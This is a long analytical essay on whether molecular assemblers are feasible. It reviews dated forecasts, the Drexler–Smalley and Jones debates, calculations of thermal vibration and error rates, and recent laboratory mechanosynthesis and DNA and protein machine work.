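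The British science historian James Burke gave the latest date, in a September 2013 essay about life ninety years in the future. He supposed that worldwide distribution of kits for a "nano-fabricator" would begin in 2040. The machine would turn dirt, air, water and a little acetylene gas into almost anything. It could also copy itself, so everyone would have one by 2042.

Burke's two years are more plausible than they sound. Going from one machine to more than eight billion takes 33 doublings, so each machine would have to copy itself about every 22 days. In 1985 Drexler had imagined one assembler multiplying into a ton of them in about a day. The 2040 date is weaker, because Burke assumed it in order to describe the world that would follow. His essay would read much the same with 2060.

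### Always twenty years away?

Lewis wondered whether atomically precise manufacturing "always appears to be about 20 years in the future". The dated forecasts give him some support:

| Forecast | Made in | Date | Years ahead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, interview | 1992 | 2007 | 15 | a sequence of steps |
| Drexler, *Wired* | 1993 | about 2015 | 22 | extrapolation |
| Drexler, planning advice | 1994 | 2004–2014 | 10–20 | judgement |
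| *Wired* panel, mean | 1995 | 2011 | 16 | judgement |
| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | 2014–2024 | 10–20 | judgement, with a method for finding the steps |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2025 | 20 | extrapolation |
| Burke | 2013 | 2040 | 27 | an assumption |

On Drexler's 1992 schedule, assemblers should have been about three years away in 2004, but Freitas and Merkle still thought one to two decades plausible that year. The estimated wait had hardly shrunk in twelve years, even though some of the underlying science had moved quickly. By 2006, according to Drexler, researchers could design and make a new protein in weeks and a precise DNA structure of a million atoms in a working day. Either this progress was on the wrong steps, or the remaining steps were larger than the early forecasters had thought.

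Several forecasts agree on ten to twenty years, but many of the forecasters knew and influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Merkle had designed molecular machine parts with Drexler. Kurzweil endorsed the 2006 edition of Drexler's book, writing that he saw a clear roadmap to the full technology "over the next couple of decades". Even Smalley gave his 1997 interview after speaking at a Foresight conference, and he affectionately called the people there a fan club.

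He also said that chemists had initially regarded the field as a lunatic fringe. People who dismiss a technology don't usually predict when it will arrive, so the forecasts above come mostly from people who already believed an assembler was possible. The AGI-09 survey had a similar bias, but other surveys had asked wider groups of researchers about human-level AI, who often gave later dates. The closest these assembler forecasts come to a wider view is the minority mentioned by Freitas and Merkle, who expected an assembler to take more than four decades.

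## Could a molecular assembler work?

No known law of physics rules out a molecular assembler, but nobody has a tested plan for building one. Drexler's calculations reasonably support the claim that a stiff enough machine could place molecules accurately at room temperature. They don't show how to make the first such machine, or whether a factory full of them would run well enough to be useful. Much of the public argument has failed to distinguish between these claims.

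### Drexler's argument

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, Drexler (1991) made the technical case for building with positioned molecules. A year later he turned the thesis into the textbook *Nanosystems*.

Drexler's argument for the assembler starts from living cells. Ribosomes build proteins one amino acid at a time, and other protein machines contract muscles or pump molecules through membranes. So molecular machines can build precisely at room temperature, even though heat keeps everything around them moving. The British physicist Richard Jones, who became one of Drexler's main critics, called this Drexler's most compelling argument in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, August 2004).

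In 1981 Drexler proposed following cells quite closely, by designing new proteins and using them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules. The machines in *Nanosystems* are much less like cells. They consist of stiff, diamond-like parts, including gears, bearings and conveyor belts, and work in a sealed space with no liquid. Cells don't show that such machines can build anything, so the case for them depends on separate arguments about position and stiffness.

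In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random. If a molecule has two similar reactive sites, a chemist may struggle to make only one of them react. A machine could control where the bond forms by holding the second reactant against the chosen site and away from the other.

Positioning molecules precisely could also make a reaction faster. Drexler pointed out that a machine could hold two reactants in the best orientation while thermal vibration drives them together more than a trillion times a second. Even if only one collision in 100,000 succeeded, the reaction would take about a tenth of a microsecond on average. Allowing more time would make it much more reliable. The reaction would still be incomplete about once in 22,000 attempts after one microsecond, but only about once in 500 million after two.

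*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces one of the reactions Drexler had in mind. The tool holds a carbon atom at its end by a double bond. The arm pushes this atom into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it bonds without an energy barrier. The arm then twists the tool 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond between the tool and the carbon atom, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the atom on the workpiece.

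### How far would the tool shake?

Heat makes every part of a machine vibrate, and a tool that shakes by more than the distance between atoms can't choose where to put one. The size of the vibration follows from a short calculation. A part held by a spring of stiffness s stores an energy of ½sx² when it is a distance x from its proper place. At temperature T, heat gives this motion an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives:

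variance of position = kT / s

At 300 K, or 27 °C, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, the variance is 4.14 × 10^-22 square metres. Its square root, the typical displacement, is about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the tool would typically be off by about 13% of a bond length.

According to AccessScience, thermal vibration is a far more important source of displacement in nanomechanical parts at room temperature than quantum uncertainty. The thermal displacement varies with the square root of the temperature, so cooling the parts to 77 K with liquid nitrogen would only halve it.

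Stiffness varies far more than temperature does. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, which Robert Freitas published in 1999, gives typical values, and the formula turns them into displacements:

| What resists the motion | Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between molecules with no bond between them | 0.1 | 0.20 nm |
| The arm in the example above | 10 | 0.020 nm |
| Resistance of a chemical bond to bending | 30 | 0.012 nm |
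| Resistance of a chemical bond to stretching | 400 | 0.003 nm |
| A diamond-like block 1 nm across | 1,000 | 0.002 nm |

A molecule that only rests against a tool would wander by more than a bond length, so the tool has to hold it with chemical bonds or in a close-fitting pocket. The arm behind the tool also has to be stiff. A rod's stiffness against bending falls with the cube of its length, so a solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long, fixed at one end, has to be about 16 nanometres thick to reach a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. A protein rod of the same shape would be a few hundred times softer and would shake 15 to 20 times as much. This is why Drexler wanted diamond-like materials for his advanced machines.

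Whether 0.02 nanometres is good enough depends on how far off the tool can be before the wrong bond forms. Suppose an error happens whenever the tool strays by more than half a bond length along one line. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this would happen about once in 6,500 attempts. At 20 newtons per metre, it would happen about once in 11 million. Real reactions would have different tolerances, but a modest gain in stiffness should still reduce errors enormously, and a modest loss should make them too frequent for the machine to work.

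### A million steps

A carbon cube made in a million steps, one atom per step, would be only about 18 nanometres across. If each step has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that all million succeed is (1 − p)^1,000,000:

| Chance of an error per step | Chance of a flawless million-step product |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 × 10^-44 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% |
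| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

With the tolerance assumed above, the arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would make about 150 errors in a million steps and essentially never produce a flawless cube. The arm twice as stiff would produce one about 92% of the time.

A machine that checks its work along the way does not need near-perfect steps. Suppose it has an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per atom and builds a thousand blocks of a thousand atoms each. About 99% of the blocks will be flawless. If the machine can find and discard the bad ones, and joins the good ones with the same error rate per join, the finished product also has about a 99% chance of being flawless, compared with 1 in 22,000 for a machine that never checks. This assumes the checks catch every error, which may be difficult when the error is one misplaced atom inside a solid block.

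According to the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), practical manufacturing, like biology, depends on error correction of this kind. Simple self-assembly, in which parts drift into place, has no error correction, so its yield becomes negligible once a product has enough parts. Even with accurate positioning, an assembler would therefore need inspection and sorting to make anything complicated.

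### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who in 1995 had predicted the first assembler would be built in 2000, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that no such machine could work. He repeated his 1997 objection that a robot's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. He pictured a separate finger for each atom around the reaction site, which would leave too little room for them all. The Foresight Institute quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

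Drexler challenged Richard Smalley in an open letter in 2003, and Rudy Baum published it that December with three further letters between them. Drexler answered that none of his designs had the fingers Smalley described. His tools would hold reactive molecules, and the atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

This answers the fat fingers problem well. By Freitas's figures, a chemical bond resists stretching 40 times as strongly as the example arm resists displacement, so most of the atoms don't need anything else to hold them. Smalley treated Drexler's answer as a concession that fingers can't place single atoms. He then argued that larger building blocks would need more fingers because they contain more atoms, but this doesn't follow if the atoms hold one another in place.

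Stickiness is a more serious problem, since a tool does have to let go. In Drexler's carbon reaction, the twist makes this possible by weakening the bond to the tool while leaving the bonds to the workpiece strong. Designers would need a comparable solution for every reaction on their list. If the wrong bond broke, the tool might keep the atom or leave a piece of itself behind, and the next step would start with a damaged tool or workpiece.

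Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. When molecules react, many atoms have to move together in a particular way, and an arm that pushes and turns controls only a few of those movements. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the engineer should change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of conditions and products would work reliably.

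The dispute depends on how long that list must be, which neither man could settle in a letter. A short list might be enough for a machine that makes only diamond-like parts from carbon and hydrogen, and such a machine could still be very useful. Making almost anything requires a much longer list. Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that assemblers will not be able to build everything that could exist.

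Philip Moriarty, a physicist who studies surfaces at the atomic scale, took a position between Drexler and Smalley. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Drexler had chosen a clever and careful example in *Nanosystems* that took account of the main problems of surface science, and that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the proposal. But he had never understood why anyone claimed that the scheme would extend to practically all the elements. This seems the fairest judgement of the exchange, because Smalley's doubts about a long list of reactions were a good objection to the broader claims, even though his argument about fingers was a poor one against the diamond example.

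### Does an assembler need water?

Drexler's open letter said that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, don't need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that the arm would have something like an enzyme at its end, and agreed that such a tool could do precise chemistry. He then asked where the machine would get its enzymes, how it would recognise a damaged one, and how it would detect and correct errors.

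Smalley's main question was about water, because the enzymes he had in mind work only in water and so can't make anything that water would destroy. Living things don't make steel, titanium or silicon crystals, and he thought a machine that relied on enzymes would be limited to much the same products as biology. If the machine did its chemistry without water, he thought it would need methods that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

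Drexler replied that his nanofactories contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from hot gases, so he saw no reason why their chemistry should need a liquid. He also proposed fixing groups of atoms next to the reaction site, where they could imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst. His letter didn't describe a specific arrangement for doing this, so Smalley had some reason to call the answer incomplete.

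Smalley overstated the limits of biology. The National Research Council describes enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life, proteins that engineers have modified to bind explosives and poison gas, and a protein complex in photosynthesis whose surroundings are quite unlike ordinary water. These examples suggest that the choice between "water-based life" and "unknown chemistry" was too stark, although none of them is an enzyme that can build a silicon crystal in a vacuum.

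Drexler also planned to use a series of machines. The earliest would work in a liquid and make parts for better ones, so the limits of water-based chemistry apply to the first machine, which nobody has built, but not necessarily to the last.

At the end of the exchange, Smalley concluded from Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy that Drexler privately agreed the idea couldn't work, and accused him of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but still thought the assembler Drexler wanted was impossible. The Foresight Institute nevertheless announced that he now accepted assemblers with enzyme-like tools.

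The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had managed to sustain a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. This supports Drexler less than it seems to, because many scientists thought his proposals were too far from anything they could test to merit detailed criticism. Drexler's open letter had ended with Smalley's own remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, while one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler's dates have certainly proved too early.

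### Jones and the physics of small machines

Jones didn't think Drexler's machines contradicted any physical law, but he thought their supporters underestimated how differently things behave at the nanoscale. He considered Drexler's route the least likely to deliver results of those he examined.

Jones first addressed the argument from cells. Drexler had reasoned that if evolution could make such good machines from soft, unpromising materials, engineers with better materials should be able to do better. Jones replied, according to Physics World, that cells are soft for good reasons. They use Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules, to move things around, and strong surface forces to pull parts together. On this view, cells are good evidence that soft machines can work in water, but not that diamond gears can work in a vacuum. That seems right, and it makes Drexler's design depend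 more on his calculations.

Jones thought Brownian motion would make it very hard to achieve the close tolerances that ordinary engineers take for granted. Some of his examples were tiny submarines in the bloodstream, which liquid would batter from all sides. Parts in a vacuum-filled factory would still vibrate. The formula kT/s depends only on temperature and stiffness, so at a given temperature, a part of the same stiffness vibrates as much in a vacuum as in liquid. A vacuum therefore doesn't answer Jones's objection, though stiffness at least partly does. A designer can make a short, thick arm stiff enough, but every joint and bearing between the arm and its base reduces that stiffness.

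The next difficulty is that neighbouring surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale, and Jones expected moving parts to stick together or suffer too much friction. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on this subject, which analyses shafts that turn inside close-fitting sleeves. Attraction matters less there than one might expect, because the sleeve pulls on the shaft from all sides and turning the shaft doesn't separate the surfaces.

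The bumpiness of the atoms resists the shaft's turning, but a designer can make most of the bumps cancel out. If the shaft has 13 evenly spaced bumps and the sleeve has 17, they never all line up together. As one bump climbs, another descends, leaving very small ripples of resistance that repeat 221 times per turn. This is much harder to achieve with a gear, a clutch or an arm that has to touch many different workpieces. So Drexler had answered the objection about surface forces for well-chosen parts on paper, but Jones was worried about whole machines.

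Jones also doubted that small diamond parts would keep their shape. In a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he pointed out that the outer one or two layers of atoms in a very small diamond crystal spontaneously rearrange into graphite. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of his views, gives adamantane as a counterexample. This molecule is a ten-carbon piece of diamond lattice with hydrogen on the outside, and chemists can melt it at 270 °C and recrystallise it without turning it into graphite.

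Adamantane shows that hydrogen can protect even a tiny diamond surface, but a machine building on that surface has to remove some of the hydrogen to make room for the next atom. The exposed atoms might then rearrange before the tool arrives. Whether they would depends on the shape of the surface and the order of the steps, so a designer would need to check each stage of construction as well as the finished part.

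Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of Jones's points were research challenges rather than "showstoppers", and that supporters had known about them for years. The magazine's contents page overstated the disagreement by saying that the proposed robots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* points out that this line was not the article's subtitle. Both sides thought the machines were physically conceivable and that important problems remained, but they disagreed about how likely anyone was to solve them.

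Later developments have supported Jones on that question. He had set supporters six challenges, the last of which was to produce a feasible plan for getting from present tools to the first machines. Asked about the challenges later, in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he said there had not been a great deal of progress. The company Nanorex had released design software that helped with three of the six, but its work seemed to have stopped around 2008, and he knew of no progress on two others. Whether or not the challenges were ordinary research problems, very few people were working on them.

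### What two national academies concluded

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering, studied nanotechnology for the British government in 2003 and 2004. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants in a workshop held for the study thought the self-replicating "nanorobots" of science fiction were probably physically impossible to build. The final report of July 2004 was more cautious. It found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, which leaves open whether such machines are physically possible.

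Neither statement is about whether the nanofactory in *Nanosystems* could work, since that design doesn't have to move around or copy itself from raw materials it finds. Drexler had made much the same point in his exchange with Smalley, but the British study mainly addressed the public fear that self-replicating machines might escape and consume everything.

The US review addressed the question more directly. Congress had asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing, and the National Research Council's committee also chose to consider machines that build complex products with molecular precision. It found them hard to assess because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. The theoretical arguments used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet make, and the committee didn't think the arguments amounted to a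 research plan.

The committee compared this work with a 1903 paper on space rockets by the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and with studies of "space elevators", cables that would carry loads into orbit. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Respectable calculations supported both ideas, which suggests that calculations alone are not enough to predict when a technology will be built, or even whether it will be.

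The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. Supporters took this as encouragement, and the Foresight Institute reported it under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline is accurate, but experiments can be worth recommending even if they are likely to fail.

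The committee gave one rough date, for atomic-scale chip-making. If chip makers kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. The committee warned that this depended on developments nobody could predict. Atomic-scale chip-making would only pattern surfaces, so achieving it would not produce an assembler.

### Building the first machine

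Even if Drexler's calculations are correct, engineers face a circular problem, because they need a stiff, accurate machine to make the stiff parts for one. The National Research Council made a milder version of this point, saying that such structures might be easy to build, but only with tools that don't yet exist. A computer model can show that a diamond gear would hold together, but not how to make one.

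*Nanosystems* proposes to escape the circle in stages, much as Drexler did in his 1985 talk and his 1992 interview. The first machines would be soft, made of protein or similar molecules, and only later ones would work without liquid and handle diamond-like materials.

Each stage has to produce something good enough to build the next, which is the least supported part of the plan. A protein machine is soft, so by the displacement formula it has to work with larger blocks or accept more errors. It would also have to make parts stiffer than itself. That isn't impossible, since a blacksmith's soft hands can make a hard tool, but the plan needs a specific set of reactions that works in a liquid and yields stiff parts in the right shapes.

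Supporters are fairly open about how much work remains. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list from the website of Freitas and Merkle's book, begins by saying that engineers must overcome a great many challenges just to show that the diamond approach is feasible. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) reviewed the early chapters of *Nanosystems* more than thirty years after it was published and found that the mathematics held up well enough to be interesting but that few relevant experiments existed. The theory deserves some credit for lasting this long without being refuted, but it would deserve much more if people had been testing it.

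### From one tool to a factory

A single working assembler would be a scientific triumph with almost no economic value, because it would take over a billion years to make a gram of anything. The grander forecasts depend on very large numbers of tools working together. Freitas and Merkle describe the design in *Nanosystems* as a factory that takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes objects weighing about a kilogram in about an hour. It has ten stages. The smallest machines make tiny blocks, and each later stage joins blocks into larger ones until the product is about 20 centimetres across.

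A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each tool placed a million atoms a second, the factory would need about 1.4 × 10^16 tools to place them all in an hour. If each tool contained a million atoms, together they would weigh about 0.3 grams. Even if each needed a thousand times its own weight in arms, conveyors and controls, the total would be only around 300 grams. Drexler also argued that moving parts naturally run faster as they shrink, so a part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

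Heat is a tighter constraint. If placing each atom wasted as much energy as it takes to break one carbon–carbon bond, the factory would give off about 8 kilowatts, as much as several electric heaters. The electricity would be cheap for most products, at about 8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. But the factory would need a way to remove heat from densely packed machinery, and any part that warmed up would shake more. The National Research Council thought that factories making large objects would need near-perfect energy efficiency. That seems too strict for an expensive one-kilogram product, but it may be about right for building materials, which have to be very cheap.

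Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, still maintained that models of stiff structures show that factories of this kind can work at high speed. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that he considered his analysis of an older idea, small mobile assemblers, more uncertain than his analysis of factories. His confidence in the factories comes from ordinary mechanical and thermal calculations, which are probably the most reliable part of the work. The error rates are much less certain. A factory with 10^16 tools would carry out about 10^22 operations a second, so even an error rate of one in a trillion would mean ten billion errors every second. The factory would have to detect most of them, discard the faulty blocks and keep running with its broken tools switched off. Nobody can calculate how well that would work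 until somebody has measured how the tools fail.

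## How close has laboratory work come to a molecular assembler?

Researchers have achieved mechanosynthesis, but nobody has built anything close to an assembler. In 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon and joining some of them into short chains. About 93% of the attempts it counted succeeded. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms, and the experiments ran at 4 K, or −269 °C. Chemists and biologists can make much larger precise structures, in trillions of copies, but they rely mostly on self-assembly.

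### Moving atoms with a tip

In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials by dragging xenon atoms across a nickel surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The atoms were only weakly bound to the surface, so the tip could move them without breaking any strong chemical bonds. Building a solid object is harder, because its atoms are strongly bonded to their neighbours.

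In 2003 a Japanese group removed a chosen silicon atom from a silicon surface by pressing on it gently with the tip of an atomic force microscope, and also put a single atom back into a hole made this way. In 2008 a team with two of the same members found that pressing could swap an atom on the tip for one in the surface, and used such swaps to write patterns at room temperature. The swaps changed which atom sat at each site but didn't build anything upwards. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as examples of limited control in three dimensions.

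The probe method with the most practical results so far removes selected hydrogen atoms from a layer covering a silicon surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which senses a surface through a tiny electric current, and send enough current through its tip to knock the atoms off. Then they let in a gas whose molecules react only with the bare spots. Researchers have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single atom and components for quantum computers.

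Like the machine Drexler proposed in 2015, this method positions the reaction site but not the reactants. The gas molecules arrive in random orientations, which limits precision. So far, precise placement works for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic, and a few starting molecules. The process also takes a lot of time and skill. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) calls fabrication time a "fundamental problem" and recommends automating the work.

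### Turning the microscope around

An ordinary microscope tip is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. Touching a surface can rearrange them, so the next touch may have a different result. CBN's answer was to swap the roles of the tip and the surface. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had spent decades designing mechanosynthesis on paper, are among the co-authors of its papers. The company's procedure, as Barrera and colleagues describe it, goes roughly like this:

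1. Etch a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat blunts the point and leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, on which the building will take place.
2. Scatter tall molecules over a second piece of silicon. Each has three legs, a rigid cage for a body, and a head made of two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. These molecules are the tools.
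3. Scan the pyramid over one of them. The molecule is much sharper than the blunted pyramid, so the resulting image shows the end of the pyramid in atomic detail.
4. Remove the iodine cap with a voltage, which leaves a very reactive carbon atom at the top.
5. Line up the tool with the chosen spot, set the voltage to zero, and bring the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, try again 0.05 nanometres closer.
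6. Once the image shows that something has reacted, move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

In the first published test, run at 4.4 K, the tool removed a single hydrogen atom from the chosen spot in 27 of 28 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

### Adding carbon and removing silicon

Adding atoms was harder, because the tool's carbon pair has to bond to the silicon and then come loose from the germanium atom that holds it to the cage. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports calculated strengths of 5.18 and 5.21 electronvolts for the two bonds, which are too close to predict reliably which would break. On bare silicon, the tool delivered its carbon in only 54% of attempts. In many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, an example of Smalley's sticky fingers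 problem.

CBN used a different solution for each purpose. To add carbon, the experimenters covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms at the target, leaving only one convenient site for the carbon pair. To remove silicon, they shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool never left its carbon behind.

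| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Longest example shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | 1 atom |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | about 5 operations, including removals |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | 9 pairs |
| Add a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | as above |
| Extend one of two pairs to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | 1 chain beside a pair |
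| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | 2 chains side by side |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | – |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | about 10 atoms |

The four-carbon chains matter most for an assembler. To make such a chain, a tool has to add carbon to carbon that an earlier tool put there, and building anything larger than a surface pattern requires this ability. Cowie and colleagues found no earlier report of the structure.

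The success rates are impressive for single reactions but far too low for manufacturing. Making two chains side by side takes four transfers, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance that all four succeed. At 93% per transfer, nine in a row would work about 54% of the time, and a hundred in a row about once in 900 attempts. A million-step product would need an error rate of about one in a million, roughly 70,000 times lower than the current 7%.

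Removing silicon may be much more reliable, but 163 successes out of 163 are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%. A success also meant only that the tool removed silicon and left no carbon. Sometimes a single approach also dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose on the surface. Blue and colleagues showed that another tool could pick up the loose atom. They reasonably call this a preliminary form of error correction, since it fixes one kind of mistake that a person has already found.

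These experiments also took place in much easier conditions than Drexler's designs assume. By the displacement formula, heat moves a part of given stiffness almost nine times as far at room temperature as at 4 K. The silicon results at 77 K are therefore encouraging, but nobody has reported adding carbon this way at room temperature. The bare silicon around a build site would also have to stay clean and unreacted for long enough.

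These results call for some caution because they come from a company, CBN, that hopes to sell the technology and has filed patents. The papers are preprints, and Blue and colleagues say that their underlying data are the company's intellectual property, though academics can ask for more. The experimenters identify the products by comparing microscope images with simulations, which can't settle every detail of the bonding. But the carbon paper reports 351 attempts, including the failures, and several kinds of evidence point to the same structures. The central claim is probably right, but a repeat by an outside laboratory would make it much more secure. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) calls the carbon result a step closer to molecular assemblers but "not quite yet the leap".

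### How long would a billion atoms take?

The CBN papers don't give a rate in atoms per hour, so any figure is an estimate. The experimenters take a new image each time they go 0.05 nanometres deeper, and they have to find, check and activate a fresh tool for every transfer, so one transfer a minute would be fast. Each transfer adds two carbon atoms, so that rate would add 120 atoms an hour.

A cube of a billion carbon atoms, packed as in diamond, would be about 180 nanometres wide, less than the wavelength of visible light. A single instrument placing 120 atoms an hour would need about 950 years to build it, working without a break. At one transfer an hour, the work would take 57,000 years. At today's error rate, the cube would also contain more than 30 million mistakes.

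At 100 transfers a second, the same instrument could finish the cube in 58 days. But a gram of carbon has 50 trillion times as many atoms, so it would still be out of reach at that speed.

### Machines made of molecules

Chemists and biologists can work with enormous numbers of molecules at once, usually in a liquid, but they have difficulty controlling what each one does.

In 2017 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a programmable molecular machine. It moves an attached molecule between two sites, and the site where the molecule reacts affects the shape of the product. By choosing the order of the moves and reactions, the chemists could favour any one of four products that contain the same atoms in different spatial arrangements. Like an assembler, the machine can be given different instructions to make different products. But it can make only these four, and it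 produces the chosen one in excess, not as a pure sample.

DNA makes it possible to build larger frames. According to Shvydun and colleagues, a typical flat piece of DNA origami has around 200 points where a chemist can attach something specific, in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are therefore about 7 nanometres apart, more than 40 times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The atoms within the DNA are in known places, but a designer can't choose a new position for each of them. Still, a single small batch contains about a trillion copies, and researchers have also made boxes, gears and rotors.

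Some DNA structures also move on command. In 2018 a group in Munich reported a 25-nanometre arm on a DNA platform 55 nanometres square. Electric fields could swing the arm between chosen positions within milliseconds. It could carry molecules, but it didn't assemble them into a product.

In principle, a moving arm with a supply of building blocks could work as a printer. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) discusses a workshop on this idea organised by Drexler and Marblestone, who was then at MIT. Their printer would assemble itself from DNA or similar parts. External signals would move its working end one step at a time, and at each position it would add a block about a nanometre wide containing a few hundred atoms. A few milligrams of parts would yield about a trillion printers, all following the same instructions.

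Most people at the workshop thought more conventional methods, such as direct self-assembly, could probably make anything a first printer could usefully make. By the second day they agreed that building one would still be worthwhile as a demonstration. Marblestone estimated the cost at about $50 million over five years, and Drexler's figures work out to between $30 million and $100 million. Ten years later, nobody seems to have reported a working printer of this kind.

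Proteins may be a better material than DNA. *Inability to Perform Chemistry with Direct Positional Control*, an entry in a database of research problems, says DNA is in some ways much less precise and versatile than protein, and suggests using modular proteins as building blocks. The main obstacle is now assembling proteins rather than designing them. *Universal Fabricators*, a £50 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, calls this the "Protein Assembly Problem", meaning that nobody can yet direct trillions of proteins to organise themselves into a material large enough to hold.

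ARIA is funding 11 teams that aim to make hollow optical fibres, membranes with exact pore sizes, and magnets without rare-earth elements. They use proteins as templates on which other materials form, with no machine putting each part in place. If the programme succeeds, it could deliver some of the benefits people expected from assemblers without anyone building one, which would make forecasts about "nanotechnology" even harder to score.

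### The main bottlenecks

In the same 2016 conversation, Drexler said he knew of no promising approach to atomically precise manufacturing based on molecular tools and scanning probes. He explained that individual reactions were hard to get working and unreliable when they did work, that a useful object needed a long series of them, and that a single irreversible mistake would ruin it. He had also seen no credible plan for making a three-dimensional mechanical device this way, and the instruments were too large to run many tools at once. CBN has since made good progress on the first problem, but much less on the others.

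The chemistry of the tools still limits what anyone can build. CBN's tools can remove hydrogen or silicon and add carbon in pairs. A machine for making diamond parts would need more reactions, and they would have to work at edges and corners as well as on a flat surface. Changing one atom and the legs of a tool stopped it from leaving carbon behind. This shows how much a chemist can improve a reaction by redesigning the tool, but it also suggests that a small change in the workpiece could spoil a reaction that had been working. The success rate already falls from 92% to 84% when the tool extends a carbon pair beside a finished chain.

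Tips also wear out or change. The semiconductor roadmap lists better and more stable tips among the field's needs, and reports promising attempts to recondition them with machine learning. CBN avoids most repairs by using each molecule only once, but it must constantly search for new ones. One of the company's microscopes could scan an area of 10 by 7 micrometres. If each tool needs a patch about 100 nanometres wide to keep its image separate from its neighbours', that area holds about 7,000 tools, enough for 14,000 carbon atoms. A billion-atom cube would use up more than 70,000 such areas.

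The pyramid can go through the 1,200 °C treatment at least a dozen times and come out clean. But the workpiece sits on the end of the pyramid, so the treatment would presumably destroy whatever the experimenters had built there. They can easily replace a bad tool, but they have to start again if the workpiece is bad.

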